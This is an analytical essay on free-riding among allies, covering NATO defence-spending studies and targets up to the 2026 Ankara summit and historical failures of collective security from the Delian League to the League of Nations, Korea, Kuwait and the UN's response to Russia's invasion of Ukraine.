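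Suppose the small state's forces also guard its own coast, and that after it has bought *s* units, another unit is worth an extra 7 − *s* to it alone. It now buys 4 units, because at a total of 14 another unit is worth 3 to it for the common defence and 3 for the coast. The large state buys the other 10. The small state's share of the cost rises from nothing to 29%, close to its one-third share of the benefit from the common defence.

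In 1967 NATO stopped relying on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and adopted "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role. Sandler and John Forbes expected this to make defence more of a private good and so reduce free-riding by small allies. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, report that the correlation Sandler and Forbes calculated fell from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975, and was no longer statistically significant after 1967. That fits the prediction, but the correlation also changed a good deal between 1960 and 1964, before the new strategy. Plümper and Neumayer add that weapons which protect the United States might make it more willing to defend its allies, because it would have less to fear from a counter-attack. In their view, the type of weapon matters less than how far the allies' interests coincide.

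### A small share and a falling budget

People who accuse an ally of free-riding may mean that it spends too small a share of its income on defence, or that it cuts its spending when others raise theirs. Kuokštytė, in *Transatlantic security as a political economic challenge*, draws a similar distinction between allies that miss an agreed target and those that scale back as others spend more. An ally can do one without the other. An ally that always spends 1% of its income spends a small share but doesn't react to the others, while one that cuts its spending from 5% to 4% because the others are rearming still spends a large share.

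Neither spending a smaller share of income on defence than an ally nor cutting defence proves that a country is free-riding. Plümper and Neumayer compare the United States, which has had troops in some 150 countries and has most of the world's aircraft carriers, with Denmark, whose interests hardly extend beyond northern Europe and the North Atlantic. America would probably spend a larger share of its income than Denmark even if NATO didn't exist. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding?* finds that European members shrank their armies and abolished conscription after the Cold War, but attributes part of this to a weaker sense of threat.

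Defence budgets also leave out other ways of helping the alliance. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, add foreign aid and spending on UN peacekeeping, which can prevent conflicts that would threaten all members. Countries with small armies and generous aid budgets appear to contribute more by this measure, though aid to distant countries probably protects Estonia less than military spending does.

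### How allies respond to one another's spending

Plümper and Neumayer tried to avoid the problem of America's wider interests by studying the growth of spending instead of its level. For 12 smaller allies between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how much each responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They called an ally a free rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. An ally would not count as a free rider if it fully matched every American increase, or if it ignored American spending but fully matched Soviet growth in the years when that was faster. The table shows seven of the 12 allies, with the sums taken before rounding.

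| Ally | Response to American growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Only Portugal passed the test. West Germany passed one of several further tests, so its result is inconclusive. But smaller allies didn't free-ride more than larger ones, contrary to Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. Britain, one of the largest, scored well below Denmark and Norway. Geography explained more than size did. Allies near the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, tended to free-ride less, although Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, is a clear exception.

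Under this demanding definition of free-riding, a government that raised its spending by a steady 5% a year could score close to zero, because its spending wasn't responding to anyone else's. Plümper and Neumayer also admit that an ally could pass by matching American growth from a very low starting point. They show fairly convincingly that most allies' budgets responded only weakly, if at all, to growth in the superpowers' spending. That doesn't show that the allies left defence to America, especially as their own spending grew by an average of 3.3% a year, against 1.7% for the United States.

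More recent studies test directly whether allies cut back when others spend more. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) uses data on 27 members up to 2021 and gives more weight to allies whose capitals are close together. It estimates that if all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the country lowers its own by only about 0.02% at first, but by 0.21–0.31% over 15 years. Defence budgets change slowly, so studies of only the immediate response miss most of the effect. The result held with the United States left out and with Russian spending taken into account.

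The effect is still far smaller than in the example, where the small state drops one unit of its own for every unit it can get from its ally. For a country with a tenth of the alliance's spending, a cut of 0.21–0.31% is about two or three cents for each extra dollar its allies spend. If this is right, allies do free-ride in this way, but it explains little of the gap between American and European spending.

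*The Green Peace Dividend* (2024), a study of military spending and carbon emissions, found the opposite reaction. When American policy raised the military's share of national output by one percentage point, the countries that were in NATO in 1982 raised theirs by 0.1–0.2 points over the next four years, before falling back. This might still be free-riding by Plümper and Neumayer's standard, since the allies fell well short of matching the increase, but they didn't respond by cutting their own spending.

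Free-riding also seems to depend on what the money buys. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found that between 1991 and 2022 allies free-rode most on equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. The joint-product model may explain this, because soldiers' wages support families and towns at home, while a transport aircraft can also carry an ally's troops.

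Free-riding may also have declined. In *Has the Free-Rider Problem Been Improved in NATO?*, Vo and Tran (2025) used a method that lets the links between countries' spending change over time. They found less free-riding after 1975 and a further sharp fall in March 2014, when Russia took Crimea from Ukraine. They attribute the earlier decline to NATO's strategy of flexible response. That is possible, but NATO had adopted the strategy eight years before. The timing of the later decline more clearly suggests that the threat from Russia contributed to it.

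None of these studies shows what a country would have spent outside the alliance. In the example, the small state goes from 8 units to none when it joins. Researchers at Vilnius University, in *A Quantitative and Causal Analysis of NATO Allies’ Defence Spending*, found no earlier work that had used strong causal methods to test whether membership reduces spending in this way, and planned to do so themselves. Joining in 2024 doesn't seem to have reduced Sweden's spending, which is likely to exceed 3% of its income in 2026, but the war that led Sweden to join could easily have hidden any such effect.

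### From 2% to 5%

NATO has tried to limit free-riding by setting spending targets. Its defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, and its leaders adopted it at their Wales summit in 2014, after Russia took Crimea. NATO had no way to punish members who missed it. Only three of 27 members met the guideline in 2014 and seven of 29 in 2022, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

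At The Hague in June 2025 the allies set a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks and strengthening the arms industry (NATO 2026). Each member has to submit an annual plan for reaching 3.5%, and NATO will review the targets in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption.

Unequal allies have a lot to argue about, even if a common percentage looks fair. Zeckhauser makes a similar point about Hardin's pasture: four farmers with four sheep each can easily agree to keep three each, but agreement is much harder if one has a special breed of large sheep and another makes his living from an elephant. NATO's members likewise have good reason to disagree over whether a new bridge counts as defence, especially when the member building it would have done so anyway.

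Spending has still risen. European members and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, when they raised their spending by nearly 20% after inflation. In March 2026 NATO announced that every member with armed forces had reached 2%, but revised figures in July showed that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had not. *Defence Spending* (2026), a review of the July figures by the Estonian think tank ICDS, gives NATO's estimates for 2026.

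| | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by Europe and Canada, in 2021 prices | $571 billion | $634 billion |
| As a share of their GDP | 2.3% | 2.53% |
| As a share of all NATO spending | 40.7% | 42.7% |

In 2021 Europe and Canada paid only 30.3% of allied defence spending. If the trend continues, ICDS expects them to be spending more than the United States by the end of the decade. The United States still pays more than its share by income, with 52% of the allies' GDP in 2025 but about 60% of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026).

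Olson and Zeckhauser found in 1964 that big allies paid the largest shares, but this no longer holds for the allies that spend the most relative to GDP. According to estimates reported by ICDS, Lithuania and Estonia will each spend more than 5% of GDP on defence in 2026, Latvia and Poland between 4.5% and 5%, and Greece about 3.7%. These are the largest shares in the alliance, and all five countries have much smaller economies than the United States, which will spend a little over 3%. Norway has also become the first European member to pass the United States in spending per person, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025). These figures count against the rule that big allies pay the largest shares, but less against the theory behind it, because four of the five countries are close to Russia or its ally Belarus and have more to fear than most members, and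 Greece has long armed against Turkey.

When NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, they announced more than $50 billion of new weapons purchases. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 members would already meet the broader 1.5% guideline that year, but only five would meet the core defence guideline. The broader guideline is probably easier to meet because it covers many things that governments already pay for.

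NATO members have also shifted their spending towards equipment, where George and Sandler found the most free-riding. CSIS calculates that the average member spent 13% of its defence budget on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32% in 2025, while personnel's share fell from almost 60% to 35%. The 20% target for equipment set at the Wales summit may have contributed to this shift.

### Paying for Ukraine's defence

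Ukraine is not a member of NATO, but its army protects the countries to its west by wearing down Russia's. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that most alliances might never be written into a treaty, because a shared enemy already gives states a reason to help prevent one another's defeat. Aid to Ukraine is therefore a public good for NATO's members, and each has some reason to let the others provide it.

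Kuokštytė and Kuokstis, in *Burden-Sharing in Action*, studied monthly and quarterly records of aid from NATO and European Union countries. They found signs that governments tended to follow one another, especially their neighbours and major allies, instead of giving less when others gave more, though the burden remained uneven. Governments would follow one another if, like the citizens in Margaret Levi's theory, they were willing to contribute as long as others did. But they may have given more at the same time because they were reacting to the same news from the front.

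When the United States cut back its aid, European countries and Canada in effect replaced what it used to give, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026). That fits Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which the small state starts paying when the large one stops. In the example, however, the small state replaces only 8 of the 14 units, because it doesn't value defence enough to replace them all. The Europeans and Canada seem to have replaced a larger share.

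In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO allies promised Ukraine €70 billion in equipment, assistance and training for 2026 and at least as much for 2027. ICDS describes much of this as a repackaging of a €40 billion pledge from 2024 and a European Union loan.

NATO's definition of defence expenditure leaves out military aid that a member sends directly to Ukraine. Two members with the same official spending figure may therefore be giving Ukraine very different amounts of military aid.

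### Fear of Russia, pressure from Washington or doubt about American protection

The rise in European spending has three likely causes, which are hard to separate because they grew stronger around the same time and in many of the same countries.

The timing of the rise in European and Canadian defence spending suggests that fear of Russia drove it more than pressure from Donald Trump did. According to CSIS, spending grew by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025, or about 15% a year. It rose by nearly 20% in 2025 alone, so it must have risen by about 28% in the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The geographical pattern also suggests that fear of Russia mattered more. CEPA's *European NATO's Warriors and Peaceniks* counts Germany, Poland and the eight Nordic and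 Baltic members as the countries most determined to rearm, while Spain, at the other end of the continent, rejects the 5% target.

American complaints alone seem to have achieved little for a long time. In 2011 the departing defence secretary, Robert Gates, warned that future American leaders might not accept such unequal burdens, yet three years later nearly all the allies still spent less than 2% of GDP on defence. Pressure has since become much stronger. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that America's annual "dues" would depend on whether others met their targets. If he meant its payments to NATO's common funds, the threat is rather small, and withdrawing troops would matter far more. America contributes about 15% of those funds, or roughly $0.8 billion a year, while Europe and Canada are likely to spend $634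 billion on defence in 2026.

The best sign that targets and pressure have worked is that many countries only just comply. On the revised figures for 2025, 24 members spent more than 2%, 12 of them only barely. If each had simply weighed its own danger against the cost, so many would be unlikely to end up just above the target. Pressure may therefore explain much of the increase among countries far from Russia, but it can't easily explain why the Baltic states spend around 5%.

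Doubt about American protection can discourage allies from free-riding, even though Olson and Zeckhauser thought that a threat to withdraw protection would fail. Plümper and Neumayer argue that a dominant ally can end free-riding only by convincing the others that it won't defend them if they free-ride, and that nobody will believe this while the allies' interests overlap. The threat can be more believable when it comes from a president who seems not to value the alliance. In March 2026 Trump wrote that the United States needed nothing from NATO (Al-Monitor, 2026). He has also repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. At Ankara the allies reaffirmed that an attack on one is an attack on all, but Trump later avoided saying whether America would come to their defence.

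In the example, the small state starts buying units when it thinks it can count on fewer than 8 of the large state's 14, or about 57% of them. If it thinks only half would come, it buys 1 unit, and if it thinks only a quarter would, it buys 4.5. So a moderate loss of trust may not change its spending, but a slightly larger one can increase it. The alliance may end up with more forces but less confidence that they will act together, as Olson and Zeckhauser also expected when allies fall out.

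Some of the purchases look like a response to doubts about America's commitment, or at least to American withdrawals. According to ICDS, NATO officials think Europe and Canada have filled almost 90% of the gap in air defence left when the United States reassigned its forces. Members are also jointly buying tanker aircraft, surveillance drones and early-warning aircraft, for which they have depended heavily on America. A country that feared Russia but fully trusted the Americans would have less reason to duplicate this equipment.

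### What the United States gains

Many American forces serve American purposes in Asia and the Middle East, and bases in Europe help the United States to operate there. This weakens the claim that Europe exploits the United States, which depends on those forces being a gift to the alliance. If the large state in the example gets an additional private benefit of 4 from each unit it buys, it will buy 18 instead of 14. The small state still pays nothing, but the large one buys the last four units because of its private benefit. The total is also closer to the best total, now about 18.7.

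The alliance also makes it cheaper for the United States to compete with its rivals. Plümper and Neumayer calculate that America's allies provided about 32% of NATO's spending between 1955 and 1988. Even an ally that pays less than its share adds something, and without allies America would have had to spend more to be equally strong. NATO has invoked its promise of mutual defence only once, on America's behalf, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American companies can profit from European rearmament too. Northrop Grumman, for example, makes the surveillance drones that members agreed at Ankara to buy.

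Allies that depend on American protection have reason to heed American wishes. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, an extract from a book on how America bargains with its allies, argues that the United States sometimes prefers that they not take on more of their own defence, particularly if they could then act independently. If so, some of what looks like European free-riding is a trade of American protection for influence.

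This doesn't show that the trade was good value for the United States. Nobody has put a convincing price on influence, and it doesn't always produce help when America wants it. In the same March 2026 message, Trump complained that the allies had done "absolutely nothing" to help with Iran. But if America's spending was partly buying influence, America should expect to lose some of that influence as Europe pays more. ICDS already argues that European members should be able to act through NATO without an American veto when the United States can't or won't take part.

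## Why collective-security systems have failed

Members of a collective-security system promise to act against any state that commits aggression, including one of their own. They therefore have no agreed enemy, and may later have to act against a current partner. NATO's members, by contrast, argue about who should pay, but most of them agree on which country they need protection from. Woodrow Wilson, the American president who did most to create the League of Nations after the First World War, wanted collective security to replace alliances altogether.

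Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations committed an act of war against all the others. The other members had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The League's Council could recommend how many troops each should send, but no member had to send any.

### A promise to resist anyone

Members of a collective-security system don't know whom they will have to fight, which makes it harder for them to plan together than for allies with a known enemy. Most members will also usually be far from the fighting, whereas most allies are in some danger from their shared enemy.

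Suppose 50 states have promised to stop any aggressor. Stopping a particular aggressor takes a total effort of 60, and success is worth 5 to each state because it discourages other attacks. If they split the effort equally, each gives 1.2 and gains 5. But if each state's share adds only a fiftieth to the chance of success, contributing brings that state only 0.1, so it does 1.1 better by staying out. A neighbour that values success at 100 because it expects to be the next victim gains 2 from its own share, so it will contribute. A great power that values success at 80 would make the whole effort alone if no other state contributed.

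An alliance consists mostly of threatened neighbours. In a collective-security system, the threatened neighbours change from one war to the next, and most members are not directly threatened at any given time. In a system of 50 states, each of these members can also point to 49 others that made the same promise to defend any member under attack.

Free-riding is only one reason a member might do nothing. It may have conflicting interests, because it needs the aggressor's friendship or has more to lose from fighting than from letting the victim be conquered. Or it may be willing to act but doubt that enough others will. In Thucydides, Pericles sees both neglect and conflicting interests in Sparta's league, where some allies want revenge on a particular enemy and others want to protect their property.

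| Why a member does nothing | If it were sure that enough others would act | If its own help would decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Still stays out | Acts |
| Conflicting interests | Still stays out | Still stays out |
| Doubt about the others | Acts | Acts |

Governments' statements are a poor guide to their motives, because a state that wants to free-ride has an incentive to claim that it is waiting for the others to act.

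### The Delian League

After the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion in 479 BC, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed the Delian League to carry on the war. The League was an alliance against a named enemy, so it isn't a test of collective security. But it shows what Athens, its leading member, did when others stopped contributing.

Each city in the Delian League owed ships or money every year. Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents. At a drachma a day for each of its 200 men, a warship cost about a talent a month, so this sum would have kept some 57 ships at sea for eight months. Many cities disliked long campaigns and chose to pay instead of serving. Athens spent their money on its own fleet, so a city that later wanted to leave had no experienced navy to resist with.

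Naxos tried to leave the Delian League in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos left in 465 BC after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and some markets on the mainland opposite. After a siege of more than two years, the Thasians had to pull down their walls, surrender their ships and pay what Athens demanded. The allies' contributions had become tribute, and by 431 BC Athens was collecting about 600 talents a year.

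Free-riding fits the cities that only fell behind with their payments, especially after the allies destroyed a Persian fleet in about 466 BC, because the Athenian navy still shielded a city that stopped paying. A conflict of interests better explains the case of Thasos, whose quarrel was with Athens. Doubt that Athens would fight explains very little, because everyone could see the Athenians fighting year after year. Athens solved the problem of contributions by force, but some cities then had more to fear from their protector than from Persia. Hummel and Lavoie say the same can happen to a state's own subjects.

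### American states that didn't pay

The thirteen American states also had a common enemy during their war of independence, but Congress could neither tax anyone directly nor punish a state that failed to contribute. Under the *Articles of Confederation*, which took effect in 1781, each state had to pay into a common treasury for the war in proportion to the value of its land. Each state also had to raise soldiers in proportion to its white population. The *Articles of Confederation* (Teaching American History's text) states that this demand for soldiers "shall be binding".

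The states paid roughly half of what Congress asked for in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). Of the nearly $12 million that Congress requisitioned from September 1782 onwards, they had paid about $3.5 million, or 29%, by June 1786. The total seems to include $3.8 million that Congress did not request until August 1786. Without it, they had paid about 42%. But Johnson (2005), in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*, reports that the whole 1786 requisition brought in only $663.

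The army suffered badly from the shortages. *The Mystery of State Contribution* (Dougherty 2000) describes soldiers at Valley Forge trying to get nourishment from the soles of their boots. About 10,000 men died in camp from hunger, wounds or disease. After the war, when the money was mostly needed to pay debts, the states gave even less.

Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, calculates that if defence had been a pure public good, typically one state or none should have contributed, but many more did. Dougherty (2000), in *State Contributions and Private Interests*, attributes this to the private benefits that some states also received. States were more likely to fill their quotas when the Continental army was nearby or when their citizens held a lot of the public debt, which the treasury's money would help to repay.

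Suppose a state with a tenth of the country's people pays $100 for protection worth $200 to the country as a whole. The state's share is worth $20, so it loses $80 by paying. If the army is camped in the state and also keeps British raiders off farms worth more than $80 to it, the state gains by paying. *State Contributions* therefore describes much the same thing as the joint-product model of NATO. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) reaches a similar result for soldiers. With one important caveat, states sent men more because the army protected their own interests, as the Federalists had complained, than out of duty to the union, as the Anti-Federalists had claimed.

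People at the time often attributed missed payments to the states' doubts about one another and about Congress. Edmund Randolph of Virginia said that every state used the "probable delinquency" of the others as its pretext for not paying. In *Federalist 15*, Alexander Hamilton wrote that once some states had fallen short, those that had paid more asked why they should bear more than their proper share. Robert Morris complained in his *Circular to the Governors of the States* of July 1781 that some states expected Congress never to settle their accounts. A state that believed this had good reason to hold back, since it expected no credit for paying more than its neighbours.

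Randolph's word "pretext" suggests he did not think the doubts were sincere, and the army's location supports him. An army's arrival changes what a state gets for its money much more than it changes whether the other twelve will pay. So free-riding fits the wartime shortfalls best, though doubt probably made them worse. Conflicting interests mattered more after the war. In 1786, New Jersey repudiated its whole share because its people were already paying import duties to New York and Pennsylvania.

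The economist Russell Sobel (1999) denies that the states did badly. They paid Congress a larger fraction of what they owed than their own taxpayers paid them, and a larger fraction than the federal government later collected under the Constitution. Dougherty (2001) accepts in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* that the states gave a great deal, but replies that the dispute is about whether the country got as much defence as it needed. Sobel's comparison is a good reason not to treat 42% as proof of selfishness, because eighteenth-century governments found every tax hard to collect. But it doesn't explain why payments depended on where the army was.

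### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

Members of the League of Nations had promised to protect one another against any aggressor. Japan, one of the five permanent members of the League's Council, was the first great power to break the peace. On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-east China, blew up part of the track, blamed the Chinese and seized the city of Mukden. Within five months Japan held most of Manchuria.

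China was also a member of the League, and Article 10 required the other members to preserve its territory. In October 1931 the Council voted by 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw, but the resolution failed because decisions had to be unanimous and Japan voted against it. A commission under Lord Lytton reported a year later. In February 1933 the League's Assembly accepted the report by 42 votes to 1 and refused to recognise the state Japan had set up. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria, and nobody imposed the sanctions in Article 16.

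Britain would have had to do most of any fighting because it had the strongest navy in the League. Its base at Singapore was unfinished, and a financial crisis had forced the country off the gold standard three days after the explosion. An effective trade embargo would also have needed the United States, which had never joined the League and bought about two-fifths of Japan's exports. Several small members, including Czechoslovakia, Sweden and Ireland, called for firmer action. They risked little by doing so because they had no fleets in the Pacific to lose, but they also had little to contribute beyond their support.

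Doubt about American support was reasonable, because President Hoover had ruled out sanctions. But Britain seems unlikely to have gone to war over Manchuria even with American help. Many British officials thought that Japan had some legitimate complaints, and they worried more about British property in Shanghai than about Manchuria. Conflicting interests therefore seem to explain most of Britain's inaction.

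Britain's brief arms embargo at the end of the Manchurian crisis better fits the explanation that states held back because they doubted others would act. On 27 February 1933 Britain stopped selling arms to both China and Japan and waited for other countries to do the same. None did, and Britain ended the embargo after two weeks. It was willing to lose a few contracts if others did too, but the other arms exporters apparently preferred to keep their customers.

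### Abyssinia and the missing oil

When Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935, the League acted much faster. Within days about fifty governments agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant. From November they stopped selling it arms, lending it money and buying its goods, and they banned exports of some raw materials, such as rubber and tin. They did not ban exports of oil, coal or steel, and Britain let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal.

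Fifty states accepted losses on behalf of a distant African country, which suggests that free-riding was not universal. Yugoslavia joined the sanctions even though about a fifth of its exports had been going to Italy. Under the Covenant, members were supposed to help one another bear such losses, and Britain gave Yugoslavia some compensation. Austria, Hungary and Albania, which all depended on Italy, refused to take part.

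Officially, oil was left out because members had agreed to ban only goods whose supply they controlled, since Italy could otherwise buy them from outsiders such as the United States. The American government asked its oil companies to limit their sales, but they sold Italy far more than usual. In February 1936 the League's experts reported that an embargo would work in three to three and a half months if the Americans held their sales to the normal level. If the same estimate held in November, an embargo that began with the other sanctions would have left Italy short of oil by early March, two months before its troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May. An embargo that began on the day of the report would have taken effect at least a week after the city fell.

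Doubt was only part of the reason. France wanted Italian help against Germany and had just agreed with Mussolini that the two armies would cooperate. Mussolini signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. British admirals expected to beat the Italian navy but feared losing ships they might need against Japan. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Abyssinia. The plan leaked, and the outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign.

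The Suez Canal is the best test of whether free-riding explains the failure to stop Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. Britain could have closed the canal alone, which would probably have crippled the invasion, but it kept the canal open. A state that was only free-riding would have acted once its own help was decisive. Britain and France wanted to stop Italy, but they wanted even more to keep it from siding with Germany, and they failed to do either.

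Weak sanctions may also have done harm. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the sanctions on Italy strained its finances, but also showed Germany and Japan what a stronger blockade could do. He thinks this encouraged both countries to seek secure supplies of raw materials, partly through conquest.

### Passing the buck to stop Germany

Germany threatened Britain, France and the Soviet Union directly, so all three had a much larger stake in stopping it than in saving Abyssinia. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy had also guaranteed the Franco-German border and promised to help keep German troops out of the Rhineland. When Hitler sent in about 20,000 soldiers in March 1936, France would not act without Britain, and Britain would not act. France also had a duty to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised to help, but only if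 France did so first. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Czechoslovak borderlands.

The political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder explained this in 1990 as buck-passing, in which a state relies on others to check a common enemy. They contrasted it with "chain-ganging", in which states tie themselves to a reckless ally because they can't do without it. Before 1914, governments thought attackers had the advantage and an ally might fall within weeks, so they had to join in at once. In the 1930s they remembered the trenches and thought defenders had the advantage, so each could let another state face the first attack.

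Suppose stopping Germany is worth 100 to Britain and sending an army to France would cost it 10. If Britain thinks its help would raise France's chance of holding out from 90% to 95%, sending the army is worth only 5, so Britain should keep it at home. If Britain thinks its help would raise the chance from 50% to 70%, sending the army is worth 20, so Britain should send it.

British policy followed this pattern fairly closely. In 1938 Britain planned to send France only two divisions at first. Early in 1939, after rumours that Germany would attack the Netherlands and hints from French officials that France might not be able to hold out alone, Britain agreed to raise a large army for the continent, and in April it introduced conscription. A free rider behaves this way when it finds that its own help may be decisive. That August Stalin passed the buck to Britain and France by signing a pact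 with Hitler and leaving them to fight. All three governments had overestimated the strength of the defence. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and a year later Germany attacked the Soviet Union with no western front to distract it.

Free-riding explains the small British army better than it explains Munich. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), argue that British leaders gave way at Munich so they could finish rearming, which would mean they expected to have to fight. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, also seems to have hoped that Hitler would be satisfied. The French were unsure of the British, and neither government trusted Stalin. Soviet troops could hardly have reached Czechoslovakia without crossing Poland or Romania.

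### Korea and Kuwait, where one state led

The United Nations, which replaced the League in 1945, has twice approved a large war against an aggressor. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council was able to call on members to help it only because the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the resolution, was boycotting the Council's meetings. President Truman later wrote that he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria on his flight back to Washington.

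Some fifty governments endorsed the resolution, but only sixteen sent combat troops. When the fighting stopped in 1953, the United States had about 300,000 troops in Korea, and all the other outside countries together had fewer than 40,000. South Korea had nearly 600,000 of its own. Members that voted for the war and sent nobody fit the free-riding explanation well. Some of those that did send troops had private reasons. Turkey, for example, sent a brigade while it was trying to join NATO.

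The effort saved South Korea because the United States acted like the great power in the example, which values success enough to contribute nearly everything needed for it. The United States valued success so highly because it saw the invasion as part of a worldwide struggle with communism. The war was therefore more like the work of an alliance than of a league that would have resisted any aggressor.

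The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 came closer to the theory of collective security. Within days, UN members imposed a nearly complete trade embargo, including oil, and in November the Security Council authorised force by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. The United States provided well over half of the troops, and its soldiers ran most of the risk. The Defense Department put the extra cost to the United States at about $61 billion, of which other countries promised about $54 billion, leaving American taxpayers with about $7 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pledged about $33 billion between them, Japan $10 billion and Germany $6.6 billion.

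The Saudis and Kuwaitis had an obvious reason to pay, but the others needed persuasion. In September the House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there, and within days the Japanese government raised its offer from $1 billion to $4 billion. The United States also cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's debts after Egypt sent soldiers, and it cut off aid to Yemen, which had voted against the use of force. These were the kind of selective incentives that Olson thought large groups need. No international body could have imposed them, but the United States could because it had a lot of money and many friendly countries depended on it.

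The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) traces the renewed popularity of collective security to the victory, the end of the Cold War balance between two superpowers, and the Clinton administration's preference for working through the UN.

### Whether it could work better

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who expects states to look after themselves, attacked the revival of collective security in 1994. He argued that it requires states to trust one another, even though it exists because some of them can't be trusted. Members must also agree on who the aggressor is, act against longtime allies if necessary, and give up the right to decide for themselves whether to fight. He expected them to try to shift the burden onto one another. Even if every member meets its obligations, help may come too late. Kuwait was liberated almost seven months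 after Iraq invaded it.

Richard Betts, in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* (1992), worried that if states took the promise of collective security seriously, a border war that outsiders might have ignored would draw them all in. If they didn't, they might still have neglected the alliances that would have protected them.

George Downs and Keisuke Iida, in *Assessing the Theoretical Case against Collective Security* (1994), thought critics of collective security who point to free-riding set the standard too high. A system can survive some free-riding as long as enough members act. How much it can survive depends on the aggressor's strength and on how large an advantage the other members want, such as three to one.

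| Aggressor's share of all members' strength | Share the others have to send | How much of the others' strength can stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Two-thirds |
| 20% | 60% | A quarter |
| 25% | 75% | None |

Against a minor power such as Iraq, most members can free-ride without doing much harm. Against a strong state, nearly everyone has to take part, and taking part is also far more dangerous. Mearsheimer added that a free rider saves its strength while others use up theirs, and may later become an aggressor itself. That seems unlikely with most free riders, but it would have been a reasonable worry about the Soviet Union in 1939.

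Charles and Clifford Kupchan defended a looser arrangement in *Concerts, Collective Security, and the Future of Europe* (1991). They wanted a small group of great powers to consult regularly and act together when they could, with no automatic duty to fight. In a group of five or six, free-riding is easier to see and each member's help matters more. Mearsheimer replied that such a concert is really a balance of power, and that the best example, the Concert of Europe, worked well only from 1815 to 1823.

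The Kupchans also argued that even a weak system does no harm, since deserted states can still arm and look for allies as they would have without it. This is true only if they have enough warning. Suppose a state can make itself safe by spending 10 on arms and alliances. If it trusts the system instead, it faces a 20% chance of an attack in which it will lose 100 if nobody helps. It should trust the system only if it thinks help will come at least half the time. Trusting the system turned out badly for Abyssinia. In the months before the invasion, Britain and France refused to sell arms to either side in the hope of a settlement, which hurt the Abyssinians far more because Italy made its own weapons.

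John Ruggie (1995) objected to Mearsheimer on historical grounds. After 1945 American leaders did try to manage the balance of power, but they also wanted lasting institutions, and they backed the UN, NATO and European unification against the advice of realists at the time. This shows that powerful states sometimes value institutions. It supports collective security less strongly, because NATO, the most successful of the three at defence, began as an alliance against an obvious enemy.

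### The United Nations and Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the kind of attack the UN's founders most wanted to prevent, but the Security Council could do nothing about it. Russia vetoed a resolution against the invasion the next day. In 1945 the great powers had given themselves the veto partly so that the UN could never commit them to fight one another. The Council therefore failed because of its rules, and would have failed even if no member had wanted to free-ride.

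The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only make recommendations. In March 2022 it demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, but fewer than fifty countries imposed sanctions. As with the sanctions on Italy in 1935, oil was the hardest part. The European Union took more than nine months to ban most Russian crude, while Russia's share of India's crude purchases soon rose from about 2% before the war to more than a third. Doubt that others would join the boycott can't explain India's choice, because the more firmly other countries boycotted Russian oil, the cheaper it became. India, which had abstained in the vote, was pursuing its own interests. Free-riding better explains the many governments that voted against Russia and then left the sanctions to others.

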